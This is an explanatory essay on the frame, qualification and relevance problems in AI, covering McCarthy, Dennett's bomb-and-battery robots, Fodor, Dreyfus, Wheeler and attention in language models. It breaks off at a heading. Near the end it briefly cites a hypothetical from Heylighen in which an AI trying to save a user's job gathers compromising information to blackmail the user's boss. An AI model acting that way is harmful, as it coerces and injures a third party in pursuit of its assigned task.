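The *qualification problem* is how to cope with the endless list of conditions that must hold for an action to succeed. McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) introduced it with the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle doesn't explain how boats work, so a program needs a rule that people who travel by boat from one place to another end up at the second place. The rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars. Adding those two conditions would not satisfy a determined critic, who could also demand that no passing hawk drop dung on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

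In a 1980 paper on circumscription, McCarthy imagined someone who solves the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by walking half a mile upstream and crossing a bridge. When told that the puzzle has no bridge, this person replies that nothing in it rules one out. McCarthy wanted a program to set aside both the bridge and a leak in the boat by assuming that the only relevant things are those it has grounds to believe in. He called such conclusions conjectures. He also suspected that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, but nobody had yet fully worked out the reduction.

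Simply assuming as few obstacles as possible runs into the problem that Hanks and McDermott found with the loaded gun. Suppose someone puts a potato in a car's tailpipe and then turns the key. The potato may stop the engine from starting, or something may have stopped the person from getting the potato in, so that the engine starts as usual. Each version contains one obstacle, so counting obstacles doesn't favor either. Thielscher used an example of this kind in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* to argue that obstacles need causes too. His program treats an action's being possible as a fluent, which it assumes at the start and gives up only when something causes it to change. Because nothing in the story would keep the potato out of the tailpipe, the program concludes that the potato went in and the engine won't start.

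### Telling an effect from an obstacle

A ramification is an indirect effect of an action, and a qualification is a condition that can stop the action from working. The same constraint can produce either, as in Ginsberg and Smith's example of an engine that can't run with a blocked exhaust. If there is a potato in the tailpipe, turning the key may do nothing, or the engine may start and blow the potato out. They add that a potato in an exhaust nozzle would surely not keep the space shuttle on the ground. To distinguish these cases, they specify which constraints can block each action.

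Thielscher's list of influences makes the distinction without extra marking. His example uses a turkey and the constraint that anything walking is alive. Being alive can influence walking, but walking can't influence being alive. If someone shoots a walking turkey, it stops walking as a ramification. If someone tries to entice a dead turkey to walk, the constraint could hold only if the turkey came back to life, and no causal relationship allows that. The program therefore finds no possible next state and concludes that the action can't succeed.

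Sometimes a program has to work out the effects of an action before it can tell whether anything prevents the action. In one of Ginsberg and Smith's examples, a robot's task is to move block A to where block B is standing. B is in the way unless a rigid bar connects the two blocks, in which case B moves off as A arrives. But if a third block is standing where B would have to go, the robot still can't move A.

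An overlooked qualification is usually noticed because it makes the action fail, and the plan with it. An overlooked ramification may go unnoticed because the plan can still succeed. For example, the engine may start and the car drive off even though the potato has shot from the exhaust pipe through a neighbour's window.

### Laws that nobody wrote

Ginsberg and Smith separate three difficulties in the qualification problem. The program's language may be unable to express an obstacle to an action, there may be too many obstacles to write down, and there may be too many to check. They offer solutions only to the last two. Thielscher accepts a similar limit for ramifications, conceding in a footnote that nobody can expect a program to find an indirect effect if its domain description contains no hint of one.

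Suppose grit under the box scratches the floor when the box is pushed. If no law in its theory connects pushing, grit and scratches, even a program with the best causal theory available will derive the cup's new location correctly but conclude that the floor is unmarked.

The owner can add laws about grit, spills, noise and draughts. Each law lets the program predict more effects, but also adds to the work of deriving them. Ginsberg and Smith warn that the number of potential ramifications grows exponentially with the complexity of the domain. A robot with enough laws to predict the scratch could also derive many other consequences of every push, most of which would matter to no one.

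## Dennett's robot, the battery and the bomb

A robot that knows enough to foresee a side effect still has to pick it out from everything else it could deduce. Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for this broader puzzle, the *relevance problem*. Daniel Dennett made it famous with a story about three robots. His *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) argued that it was a new and deep problem about knowledge, which generations of philosophers had missed and AI had brought to light.

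### Three robots

The first robot, R1, only has to look after itself. It learns that its spare battery is locked in a room with a time bomb that will soon explode. R1 finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, and R1 works out that an action called PULLOUT(Wagon, Room) will get the battery out of the room. It pulls the wagon out before the bomb explodes, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew the bomb was there, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring out the bomb.

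The designers decide that their next robot, R1D1, the robot-deducer, must deduce the side effects of its actions as well as the intended effects. In the same room, it forms the same plan and starts to deduce what else would follow. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just as it is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

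The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. The designers shout at it to act. It replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and putting each one on a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant, and the bomb explodes again.

Solving the original frame problem would have spared R1D1 only part of its work. The law of inertia covers the colour of the walls, so a program that assumes the law never has to prove that the colour stays the same. But the wheels do turn when the robot pulls the wagon, and the law gives the robot no reason to ignore that consequence. There are also far too many such consequences. The one about the wheels compares two quantities, and a robot that can name 2,000 quantities can form almost two million such pairs.

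Labelling makes R2D1 slower than R1D1, because it has to derive each implication before it can judge whether that implication is relevant. If there are $n$ implications, and each takes time $d$ to derive and time $t$ to label, R1D1 needs $nd$ and R2D1 needs $n(d+t)$. The designers couldn't have supplied the labels in advance either, because the same fact can be relevant in one situation and irrelevant in another. Gryz points out that if the battery were on the floor, the robot could pick it up and leave, and it wouldn't matter that the bomb was on the wagon. And if the air outside were cold enough to freeze the bomb, the temperature would matter, because pulling out the wagon would be safe.

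### Why R1 missed the bomb

R1's plan works only if the wagon carries the battery with it, so R1 must have had some way of predicting this. Dennett doesn't specify one, but the law that moved the cup along with the box would do. Let $s_0$ be the situation before the pull and $s_1$ the situation after it. R1 then has these premises:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{on}(\mathit{Battery},\mathit{Wagon},s_0) \wedge \mathit{on}(\mathit{Bomb},\mathit{Wagon},s_0)\\
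&\mathit{at}(\mathit{Wagon},\mathit{Hall},s_1)\\
&\mathit{on}(x,y,s) \wedge \mathit{at}(y,l,s) \rightarrow \mathit{at}(x,l,s)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose R1 reasons backwards from its goal, which is to have the battery in the hall:

1. By the law, the battery will be in the hall if it is on something that is in the hall.
2. The battery is on the wagon, and by inertia it will still be there after the pull.
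3. Pulling the wagon puts it in the hall, so the plan works.

None of the steps in the proof mentions the bomb. If we replace "battery" with "bomb" throughout, the same three steps prove that the bomb will be in the hall. R1 had every premise it needed for this second proof, so the bomb's move was an underived effect. Dennett makes a similar distinction between stupidity and ignorance. Someone who lights a match to look into a fuel tank is stupid rather than ignorant, since people who do this generally know that fuel burns.

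Later in the essay, Dennett blames R1's mistake on the STRIPS assumption that an action changes only what its description lists. He objects that "you don't do just one thing," a point he takes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. If he carries a plate of turkey to the table, a model that lists only the plate's movement still has the turkey in the kitchen. He thinks programmers can patch the definition of "bring" or "plate", but that doing so creates other problems.

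This diagnosis doesn't quite fit the story. If the description of PULLOUT listed only the wagon's movement, R1's model would leave both the battery and the bomb in the room, and R1 would have no reason to pull the wagon. For the story to go as Dennett tells it, a programmer would have had to list the battery's movement but not the bomb's. It is then hard to see how R1 could have deduced that the bomb would move, yet Dennett calls this an obvious implication that R1 missed.

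Deriving the bomb's movement would not have been enough if R1's goal was only to get the battery out of the room. A state with both objects in the hall satisfies that goal. What R1 has to ask about depends on how someone states the goal:

| Goal | What R1 has to prove | Does it need to know where the bomb will be? |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is in the hall | The battery is on the wagon, and the wagon will be in the hall | No |
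| The battery is undamaged when the pull ends | Pulling the wagon doesn't damage the battery | No |
| The battery is undamaged after the bomb explodes | The battery also won't be next to the bomb when it explodes | Yes |

When R1 reasons backward from the last goal, it has to consider the bomb. A bomb damages whatever is next to it, so R1 has to work out where the bomb will be, which it can do using the law about things on wagons. R1 can then reject the plan and look for a better one, such as lifting the battery off the wagon. But this works only if R1's model includes the coming explosion. A classical planner's model leaves out events that the robot doesn't cause, so in that model the battery would, by inertia, stay undamaged in the hall.

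Even the restated goal covers only the battery's safety. R1 could meet it by pulling the wagon into the hall, taking the battery off and driving away, leaving the bomb outside a neighbour's door.

### Ignoring things without inspecting them

Each robot's failure supports one premise of an argument:

1. To act well, an agent must notice the side effects that matter before it acts. R1 did not.
2. An agent that knows a lot can't derive every consequence in time, as R1D1 tried to do.
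3. It can't inspect each consequence to find out whether it is irrelevant, as R2D1 tried to do, because this also takes too long.
4. So the agent must leave most of what it knows unexamined, and the part it does use must include what matters.

In Dennett's words, that part must be "well-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration."

Dennett argues that people do this all the time without noticing. To make himself a midnight snack, he has to know that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle and that friction will keep the turkey between the slices of bread. He doesn't consciously consider any of this, but he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or that the knife was too fragile to spread mayonnaise. He concludes that his brain must somehow be using such information, since otherwise his success would be luck or magic. He also suggests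 that a snack-making robot should, at a minimum, be surprised if someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf. To be surprised, the robot must have expected the glass to come away, which takes a good deal of knowledge about glasses and shelves.

Faster computers don't get around the second premise. A faster robot can check more consequences before the bomb explodes, but a robot that knows more has more consequences to check. The third premise is easier to get around, because it rules out only inspecting consequences one at a time. A program can dismiss many facts at once, as McCarthy proposed for the robot that had moved blocks 1,000 times. It can also store facts by object, so that looking up the wagon returns everything on it. This lookup would have returned the battery and the bomb together and saved R1, but it would not have helped if the bomb had been on the floor, with a tripwire stretched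 across the wagon's path. The argument therefore allows for programs that cope, provided that they select relevant facts mainly through the way they store and retrieve knowledge.

The designers might try to handle the selection in logic by adding axioms about relevance. Dennett quotes an objection from Marvin Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. Ordinary logic is monotonic, so a new axiom can add conclusions but never remove any. Suppose the designers add an axiom that the colour of the walls is irrelevant to rescuing a battery. R1D1 can still prove that the walls will keep their colour, and can now also prove that this is irrelevant. Minsky calls these extra conclusions "annoying statements about their irrelevancy."

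Switching to a non-monotonic logic doesn't resolve Minsky's complaint. A program with the law of inertia can still correctly conclude that the walls will keep their colour. The designers want it to skip that question, and whether it does depends on how it searches for proofs. R1's backward search skipped the walls, but it also missed the bomb. Dennett thinks relevance tests may well be a good idea, but not within the deductive approach.

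### A robot with perfect probabilities

Some of Dennett's readers might say that R1 lacked good expectations about what would happen. How to form good expectations about the future from past observations is the old problem of induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Fetzer held in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of this problem, because both are about justifying some inferences about the future over others, but Hayes disputed this.

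Dennett's reply is to suppose that the problem of induction has been solved. R1D1 now has exactly the right probability for every effect of its actions that it could detect. Among other things, it believes that:

- the wagon's wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.7864;
- the door will open inwards rather than outwards, with probability 0.5;
- there will be no live elephants in the room, with probability 0.999996;
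- the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves, with probability 0.997.

Only the last belief helps save the battery, and R1D1 still has to find it among all the others. Sorting the list by probability would put the elephants above the bomb. Sorting it by how bad each outcome would be for the robot might put the bomb at the top, but the robot would first have to assess every item, and it has no time to do that.

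The reply refutes the claim that the relevance problem is nothing but induction. Induction could still help with other oversights. For example, a robot that has no law connecting grit with scratched floors could learn one from experience and then derive an effect that was previously unlisted, though it would still have to do so at the right moment.

A robot can have plenty of knowledge but no way to find the right piece of it. Dennett compares such a robot to a walking encyclopedia that walks off a cliff, although it contains entries on cliffs and gravity. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he describes how a logic-based robot at the edge would have to call up what it knew about gravity, impact, damage and brakes, and deduce that it should stop. The designers want few axioms, so that the system stays general, but then the robot has to deduce the same intermediate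 facts every time it sees a cliff. Dennett thought the Cyc project was trying to build almost exactly this encyclopedia, with facts such as the rarity of sunbathers on Cape Cod in February.

### Stereotypes and human mistakes

Minsky's frames and the similar "scripts" of the AI researcher Roger Schank offered a way to ignore things without inspecting them. The program attends to the features specified in its stereotype and assumes the rest are normal. A script for rescuing things on wagons might include a step to check what else is on the wagon. With that script, R1 would have found the bomb without deducing anything about the walls.

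Dennett accepts that such programs often behave sensibly when events follow the stereotype or a variation that someone anticipated. Otherwise they usually can't recover, and he compares them to insects that keep repeating a fixed routine after it stops making sense. A designer can add a provision for each new accident, but the program itself learns nothing. In his view, scripts are meant to solve in advance the frame problems that a particular agent is likely to meet. People rely on stereotypes too, but they make their own and can fall back on a deeper understanding when a stereotype fails. Dennett knew of no workable account of how experience might guide a person in making new stereotypes.

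Dennett also concedes that people often miss side effects they could have foreseen. They may plan how to move a piano, even walk through the whole operation, and still have to turn back because of an obstacle. He suggests that people rarely paint themselves into corners partly because they remember stories about fools who did and because they keep checking their progress.

This lowers the standard for a robot, since the argument's first premise can't be that an agent must notice every side effect that matters. It also suggests a simple remedy for R1, which got the wagon out before the explosion and so had at least a moment to check what it had brought with it. But the check would have to be broader than Shakey's, which would only have confirmed that the battery was where the plan required it to be.

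### Cognitive wheels

The essay's title comes from the question of why no large animal has wheels, even though they are an excellent invention. Some bacteria do move by rotating a tail. A *cognitive wheel* is a proposal about how thinking works that is profoundly unlike anything biological, however elegant it may be as technology.

Dennett suspected that every existing proposal for dealing with the frame problem was a cognitive wheel. Non-monotonic logics describe people as jumping to conclusions and ignoring exceptions, which everyone knew already. He found it hard to imagine that the detailed steps of McCarthy's circumscription had counterparts in the brain. But he allowed that such formal work might clarify what any reasoner, biological or not, has to be able to do.

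This criticizes the logics as psychology, but it is a weak criticism of them as engineering, because a robot that predicts the bomb's movement by a non-biological method still rescues its battery.

Dennett thought philosophers had missed the problem because they took for granted that ideas behave as their meanings require. A child spanked for taking cookies connects cookies with pain and stops taking them, but this connection doesn't explain why the idea of pain makes her hold back rather than recite poetry. To explain that, someone has to design an internal state that behaves as if it meant pain. Dennett likens philosophers who skip this step to people who explain a magic trick by saying that the magician only appears to saw the lady in half.

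Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, objects to this way of posing the problem because it assumes that a designer can reproduce the relations between meanings in the formal properties of internal symbols. Miracchi compares thinking to the way an animal regulates its temperature, which depends on many mechanisms working together with the body and its surroundings, and can't be identified with any one of them. On this view, designers should ask how computation, body and environment together produce an agent sensitive to relevance. The objection concerns what intelligence is, but R1's mistake doesn't depend on that. R1 had adequate premises about the wagon and drew too few conclusions from them.

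### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy read a 1982 draft of the essay and wrote a page or two of comments. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) agreed with most of it. He called the magician the best example of its kind he had seen, and the mayonnaise in the turkey sandwich the paper's most repugnant feature.

McCarthy's main criticism was that the walking encyclopedia has no mechanism. With nothing but knowledge, it wouldn't walk at all, so it wouldn't walk off a cliff. He wanted a reasoning program that deduces what the robot should do from sentences stating its goals and knowledge, and then does it. He admitted that no such program existed and that the difficulties of building one were poorly understood. Even a "Missouri program", which would only check the argument for getting a snack, wouldn't be easy to write.

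McCarthy also criticized the programs that did exist, most of which resembled STRIPS. He observed that they draw false conclusions from true premises and fail to draw conclusions that follow. They work because someone has debugged the particular facts they use. A program that has drawn only true conclusions may start to draw false ones when someone adds another true fact. Telling a robot like R1 more about bombs and wagons could therefore make its predictions worse.

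McCarthy also corrected Dennett's use of "frame axioms". Dennett had applied the term to general statements about what actions do, whereas McCarthy and Hayes had meant only statements about what doesn't change. McCarthy rejected the suggestion that reasoning on the assumption that "other things are equal" is distinctively human, since logic isn't distinctively human either. When a program built on stereotypes goes wrong, someone can redesign it or tell it a relevant fact. McCarthy thought this difference was important because a person can tell the program a fact without understanding how it works.

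Dennett and McCarthy also disagreed about the name. Dennett used "frame problem" more broadly than McCarthy and Hayes had meant it, and he apologised for doing so. He called the broader problem "the whole pudding", a phrase of Hayes's. He argued that if solving the narrow problem only moves the difficulty to another part of the broad one, the name should refer to the difficulty that remains. McCarthy preferred to reserve the name for the narrow problem, which he and McDermott considered essentially solved by non-monotonic reasoning. A year later, McDermott and Hanks published the story of the loaded gun, which showed that the solution was not yet complete.

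McCarthy took Dennett to be concerned with the broader problem of how to express facts about the consequences of actions and events, and he recommended McDermott's name for it, the "prediction problem". The name suits a robot that can't predict what its actions will do. It fits R1D1, with its perfect probabilities, less well, because that robot has already predicted that the bomb will stay on the wagon and still has to pick this out from what it knows about doors and elephants.

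## Can a program tell what is relevant?

Dennett's argument did not rule out a program that retrieves the right facts from memory, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone knew how to build one. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and a 1987 essay, he used the frame problem as an objection to explaining thought as computation over stored sentences.

### Botany and astronomy

Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, describe the view of the mind behind the objection. Fodor held that the senses depend on modules, each like a special-purpose computer with access only to its own database. A "central processor" with access to everything the person knows then determines what to believe. Fodor modelled it on the way scientists confirm hypotheses. A fact from any field may bear on any hypothesis, so that "our botany constrains our astronomy",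 and how much we should trust one hypothesis depends on how much we trust all the others.

Applied to an agent that is about to act, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anything the agent knows could bear on what its action will bring about.
2. Computation over sentences finishes in time only if it works on a limited set of them, marked off beforehand.
3. No set marked off beforehand is sure to contain everything that matters.
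4. So an agent that thinks by such computation will either miss things that matter or take too long.

People seem able to tell what is relevant, and Fodor concluded that this part of thinking is not computation of any kind we understand. He wrote that "the answering silence would be deafening" if someone asked why a digital computer should be a plausible model of it.

Relevant facts can include ones that people don't usually consider. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) points out that someone betting on a horse race can usually go by the horse's age, its past performance, its jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Facts also matter in combination. A wire across the floor is important to a robot only if the wagon's route crosses it. A robot with 100,000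 facts has about five billion pairs and about 167 trillion sets of three to consider before each action.

According to Ludwig and Schneider (2008), the classical theory assumes that computation responds only to properties a sentence has by itself, such as its form. Relevance isn't such a property, so the program can't go straight to the facts that matter. "The spoon is in the cup" has the same form whether the robot is moving the cup or checking the stove. The program can compare the sentence with others, but it has to fetch them first.

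Fodor described the frame problem as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, takes it to be the question of how a robot could ever be confident that it had considered everything important. A robot that stops reasoning too soon misses an effect of its action, but it has to stop at some point in order to act.

### Would people pass the test?

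AI researchers did not recognise this as their problem. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) quotes Hayes's retort that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." McDermott called his reply *We've Been Framed: Or Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem*. Both were right about the original problem. A programmer can write a successor state axiom without any theory of relevance, and having one would not shorten the list of frame axioms. But anyone who wants a robot to notice a bomb still has to meet the philosophers' challenge somehow, and Lormand observes that the same is true of anyone who wants to explain human thought as computation.

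McDermott also argued that people make mistakes, which is a more direct challenge to the objection. If people overlook relevant facts too, their success is no evidence that they have something computers lack. Sperber and Wilson imagine someone planning dinner for a grandmother. She likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso bucco, so the cook buys veal shanks, but doesn't recall that she once complained that good veal was no longer available. The choice was reasonable, although it ignored relevant evidence that the cook could have remembered.

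Dietrich and Fields go further and argue that no computer could meet Fodor's standard, and neither could a brain, since a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. They reason that people usually discover which facts were relevant only afterwards. Otherwise, medical researchers would already know which facts bear on curing AIDS. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, similarly objects that Fodor confuses everyday common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, tries to show that a mind made of modules could think flexibly. In this sketch, natural-language sentences combine the outputs of several modules, a "supposer" generates new sentences, and the mind evaluates them with principles it already uses to interpret what other people say.

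Instead of Fodor's standard, Sperber and Wilson propose that information is more relevant the more it changes what someone believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket holder than "you have won one of the three prizes", because more follows from it. It is also more relevant than a logical riddle whose solution is that the ticket won $500, because the riddle takes more effort to work out.

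This offers an answer to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Several lines of thought compete for the mind's resources, and the mind puts more effort into those producing results and drops those that have produced nothing for a while. Sperber and Wilson accept that it will sometimes drop a line of thought with great hidden potential. A robot that worked this way could stop thinking about the wagon just before it considered the bomb.

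Fodor replied that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how the mind draws the boundary between what it considers and what it ignores. As Wheeler explains, if the mind has to decide when to use a shortcut, that decision itself depends on context, but if it uses the same shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to expect it to consider what is relevant and ignore what isn't.

Sperber and Wilson partly answer this by arguing that evolution and learning have shaped what people notice. People attend to moving objects more than still ones, and seeing a snake brings their beliefs about snakes to mind. This explains how a boundary between relevant and irrelevant facts could be roughly right without anyone having calculated it. It also suggests that the boundary will be wrong for things that attract little attention, such as a still vase near the edge of a table.

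### Finding a fact and knowing to look for it

Search engines show that a program can compute quickly without a small set of sentences marked off beforehand. A search engine keeps, for each word, a list of the pages that contain it. If someone types "banana" and "mandolin", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program returns the pages on both lists. It doesn't read the billions of other pages, even though any page could have come up.

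But a person typed those two words, and a robot that looks up "wagon" still won't find a tripwire that it has stored under "wire". According to the encyclopedia, the real mystery is how a program could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task. An index of shared words would miss the connections made by analogy, which Fodor considered the purest case of the problem because it carries information between subjects that nobody had thought were connected.

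Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 to divide the job of judging relevance among many specialist processes. They drew on global workspace theory, Baars's account of how the brain combines the work of such processes. According to the encyclopedia's summary, the processes run in parallel, and a "global workspace" brings their contributions together in a state that unfolds one step at a time. If the workspace contains a plan to pull the wagon out, a process that deals with obstacles might contribute the wire and one that deals with explosives might contribute the bomb, while one that deals with wall colours would contribute nothing. If the processes really run at the same time, a thousand of them take only as long as the slowest one.

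This is a good answer to the objection that there isn't enough time. But the process that deals with obstacles still has to detect that the wagon's route is relevant to it. If several processes respond at once, something also has to select which contribution enters the workspace. Evolution, learning or a programmer would have to supply those judgements.

### Fridgeons

Fodor had a separate complaint about the law of inertia. People usually justify it by pointing out that most facts survive most actions. Some actions, such as setting off a bomb, change a great many facts, but Fodor's main worry was what should count as a fact. He defined a particle as a *fridgeon* whenever his refrigerator is on:

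$$\mathit{fridgeon}(x,s) \leftrightarrow \mathit{particle}(x) \wedge \mathit{on}(\mathit{Fridge},s)$$

When Fodor switches off the refrigerator, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. Switching off the refrigerator might change three of the household robot's 50 fluents. If someone adds a fridgeon fact for each of 10,000 particles, the same action changes 10,003 of 10,050 facts, or more than 99 percent, although the new word makes no difference to what happens in the room.

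Fodor defines a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. This is easy to handle in logic, since a planner could treat "fridgeon" as a derived predicate and apply the law of inertia only to "on". But Fodor asks what justifies leaving fridgeons out when someone claims that most things stay the same.

The encyclopedia compares this with a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Call something *grue* if it is green before some future time $T$ or blue from $T$ onwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. A program that assumes an emerald stays green predicts that it will be green after $T$, while a program that assumes it stays grue predicts that it will be blue. Both programs use the same evidence and the same law of inertia, so the choice of words decides the prediction. Grue is therefore a worse problem than fridgeons, which multiply the changes but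 don't make any prediction about the room false.

Sperber and Wilson reply that nothing further follows from inferring that a particle is a fridgeon, whereas the fact that some food is refrigerated implies that it will keep longer and taste different. This explains why a mind that saves effort doesn't bother with fridgeons, but it doesn't supply the principle that Fodor asked for. Sperber and Wilson admit that a strange set of concepts, such as astrology's, can also have rich implications, and they rely on the biological usefulness of roughly true theories to keep most thinking from going wrong. A classical planner doesn't have to choose its concepts, because a person has already picked fluents that mostly stay the same, but it also can't detect a bad choice.

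### The regress of contexts

Programmers could try to specify which facts are relevant in which context. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. But the program then has to recognise which context it is in.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, argued that using context to decide what is relevant leads to an infinite regress. To identify two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must separate features such as hair from shadows and highlights, which requires a wider context, such as a domestic scene. To recognise the scene as social rather than meteorological, it must attend to the people and not the clouds, and so on. Minsky's frames have the same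 difficulty, since a program needs a frame for recognising which frame applies.

Wheeler attributes the regress to symbols whose meaning doesn't depend on context. A further rule has to determine when such a symbol is relevant, but if that rule is made of the same kind of symbols, it needs another rule. Wheeler also cites a related puzzle from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, in which a program can't judge whether a stored item is relevant until it has retrieved the item, but needs that judgement to know what to retrieve.

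The regress of rules for choosing rules is a serious objection to a program that does everything by such rules. But it stops wherever something triggers a response directly. Smoke sets off a smoke alarm, for example, without the alarm first identifying its situation. It is harder to say how much behaviour such triggers could produce.

### Robots without a stored model

Wheeler's example is a robot that Barbara Webb modelled on a cricket. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, so she can reach him by turning towards that side. Two nerve cells link the eardrums to her movements, and the rate at which their activity fades matches the rhythm of the male's song, so a sound with a different rhythm doesn't produce the right movements. She doesn't have to classify sounds and then decide which are relevant, because the mechanism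 works only for the relevant one. Wheeler concludes that the context is built into the mechanism before anything triggers it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had applied a similar idea to mobile robots, which kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored model. Dreyfus quotes Brooks's explanation that his simulated robot could handle the frame problem because it had no internal description to go out of date. STRIPS would go back to $b$ for a cup that had moved with the box, but a robot of this kind would look for the cup. Sensors detect only the present, though, so they can't show a robot about to push a table that the vase will break. Sensing can correct a record of what earlier actions did, but a planner has to predict what the next action will do in order to avoid side effects.

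Dreyfus called Brooks's approach an important advance but thought the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to a small set of fixed features, much as ants do. He made the same criticism of Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. When a block came close, a rule determined the program's response, so the programmers had decided in advance everything that could be relevant.

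Wheeler partly agrees, and distinguishes acting sensibly *within* a context from adapting to an open-ended range of new ones. He thinks special-purpose mechanisms can handle the first and may even use representations. For example, one robot steered towards a light by building a map of obstacles from its last movement. The map recorded only which directions to avoid, and the robot replaced it after each move.

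To explain how a machine could switch between contexts, Wheeler turns to networks whose parts continually alter one another. In "GasNets", simulated chemicals spread through a small artificial neural network and change how its neurons respond, and the neurons' activity in turn affects the release of the chemicals. Researchers evolved such networks for simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler thinks mechanisms like this could plausibly support open-ended adaptation, but concedes that the evidence is "far from decisive".

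Dreyfus objects to giving stored representations even this limited role. In his view, skilled people don't search for relevant facts, because experience has changed how things look to them. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but opens a window when the room gets too warm. Dreyfus finds a possible mechanism in Walter Freeman's research on rabbits' sense of smell. Freeman reported that when a rabbit learns a new odour, the brain patterns for all the other odours shift too, so each experience slightly changes the whole system. Dreyfus thinks a machine would also need a model of a body and motives much like ours, because what matters to people depends on their needs. He sees no chance of anyone building such a model.

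A rabbit that responds to the smell of a carrot is doing something far simpler than a person who foresees that a bomb will move with the wagon it is on. Dreyfus and Wheeler do agree that a system shaped by experience doesn't have to start with neutral facts and then decide which are relevant, a point that turned out to be important.

### Learned relevance

Trained neural networks are also shaped by experience, though of a different kind. Long before language models, researchers disagreed about whether networks escape the relevance problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Haselager and van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) to support the view that networks face it too. Wheeler thought researchers of both schools had mostly avoided the problem by working in artificially restricted worlds, with few contexts and a known list of what could matter. That criticism doesn't apply to a model trained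 on text about nearly everything.

Today's language models select what is relevant in a text partly through *attention*. The network represents each word or piece of a word, called a token, by lists of numbers. From these it computes a "query" $q_i$ for the token it is working on and a "key" $k_j$ for each token up to that point. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

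where $d$ is the length of the lists. The better a key matches the query, the more the corresponding token influences the result. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries and keys so that the model gets better at predicting text.

In its standard form, the mechanism compares every pair of tokens. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons, the same as the number of pairs among the robot's 100,000 facts, and the network repeats them many times. Modern chips can do this. Later layers work on the results of earlier ones, so the network can combine three or more facts without going through every set of three. The numbers for "spoon" also come to depend on the surrounding text, such as whether someone is moving the cup or checking the stove. This removes the context-free symbols that Wheeler identified as the source of the regress.

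Attention covers only the text in the model's context window. Knowledge from training is spread across the model's weights, and the model doesn't retrieve it as sentences and judge each one. The calculation for a new token takes about the same time whether or not the text is about wagons. So Horgan and Tienson's puzzle doesn't arise in its original form, although the calculation may still fail to use the relevant fact.

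Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values, defined broadly as systematic preferences, make this selection possible by acting as "relevance filters". For example, a berry's bitter taste signals a likely poison, so an animal spits the berry out without first building a neutral model of it and then evaluating it. Without such filters, there are too many possibilities for any computer to search. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns has about $4 \times 10^{88}$ possible sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{2000}$. A language model avoids this search by generating plausible next words directly. Because people wrote the texts it learned from, Heylighen argues, what it has learned about plausibility includes their values as well as their knowledge.

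The account convincingly describes how a model can avoid an exhaustive search. People mostly write about what matters to them, so a model that has learned to continue their texts will tend to mention the bomb and leave out the number of times the wheels turn. But such a model can also miss effects that writers seldom mention, perhaps because they find them too obvious or have never noticed them.

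Heylighen draws a stronger conclusion, that knowledge and values can't be separated in a capable system, and that an AI built to maximise a single goal would run into the frame problem again. Chess programs are evidence against this. They pursue one fixed goal and play better than any person by using learned judgements about which moves deserve attention. Chess is a closed world, but the example shows that a program can judge what is relevant to its goal even when that goal leaves out everything else people care about. Heylighen's own discussion of safeguards also supports this objection. An AI trying to save a user's job might dig up compromising information about the user's boss for blackmail. The information is highly relevant to the task, but the AI could still give no weight to the harm to the boss.

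### Doing it and explaining it

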